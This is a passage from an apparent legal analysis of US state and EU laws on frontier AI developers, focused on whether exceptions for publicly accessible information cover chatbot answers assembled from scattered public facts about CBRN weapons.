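Some states have written laws for developers of the most powerful models. The first attempt was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. It made an exception for harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources.

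It is unclear whether that exception would have covered an answer assembled from separate public facts. If "information" meant each fact on its own, a developer could have defended almost any combination of public facts. But if an ordinary person could not realistically have found and combined the facts, the combination was arguably not "reasonably" accessible.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from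 a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model.

The word "form" makes this exception harder to use for information that a chatbot assembles from several sources. If twelve bus companies publish their timetables and a chatbot uses them to work out a route across a country, the route does not exist elsewhere in a substantially similar form unless someone has already published it. A dangerous plan built from scattered sources should fall outside the exception for the same reason. A developer could argue that "form" refers only to wording, but then the phrase "substantially similar form" would add very little.

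SB 53 also does not let a developer excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given the same one. This avoids a gradual rise in risk. The rule will be harder to apply to a web page that a language model wrote, because it is unclear whether the source is the website or the model.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test, based on whether a developer's actions were a substantial factor in the harm and whether the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to rewrite it along California's lines, and it takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois goes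 further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. New York and Illinois probably treat public information much as California does, but a small change to the exception's wording about form could bring assembled answers within it.

These three laws would not have applied to the killings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge, which involved guns and far fewer victims. They also don't give victims a new right to sue. Zhang and Henderson point out that the federal Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law, so it may already prevent states from regulating nuclear information. This argument applies only to the nuclear parts of these laws.

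### Duties in the European Union

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers should assess. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, so a developer could argue that a fact found in any encyclopedia does not count, even though the Act has no exception worded like California's.

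The AI Act does not itself entitle victims to compensation. A separate EU directive treats software as a product in liability cases, and member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. European courts will therefore have less reason than American ones to debate whether a chatbot is a product, but a victim will still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm.
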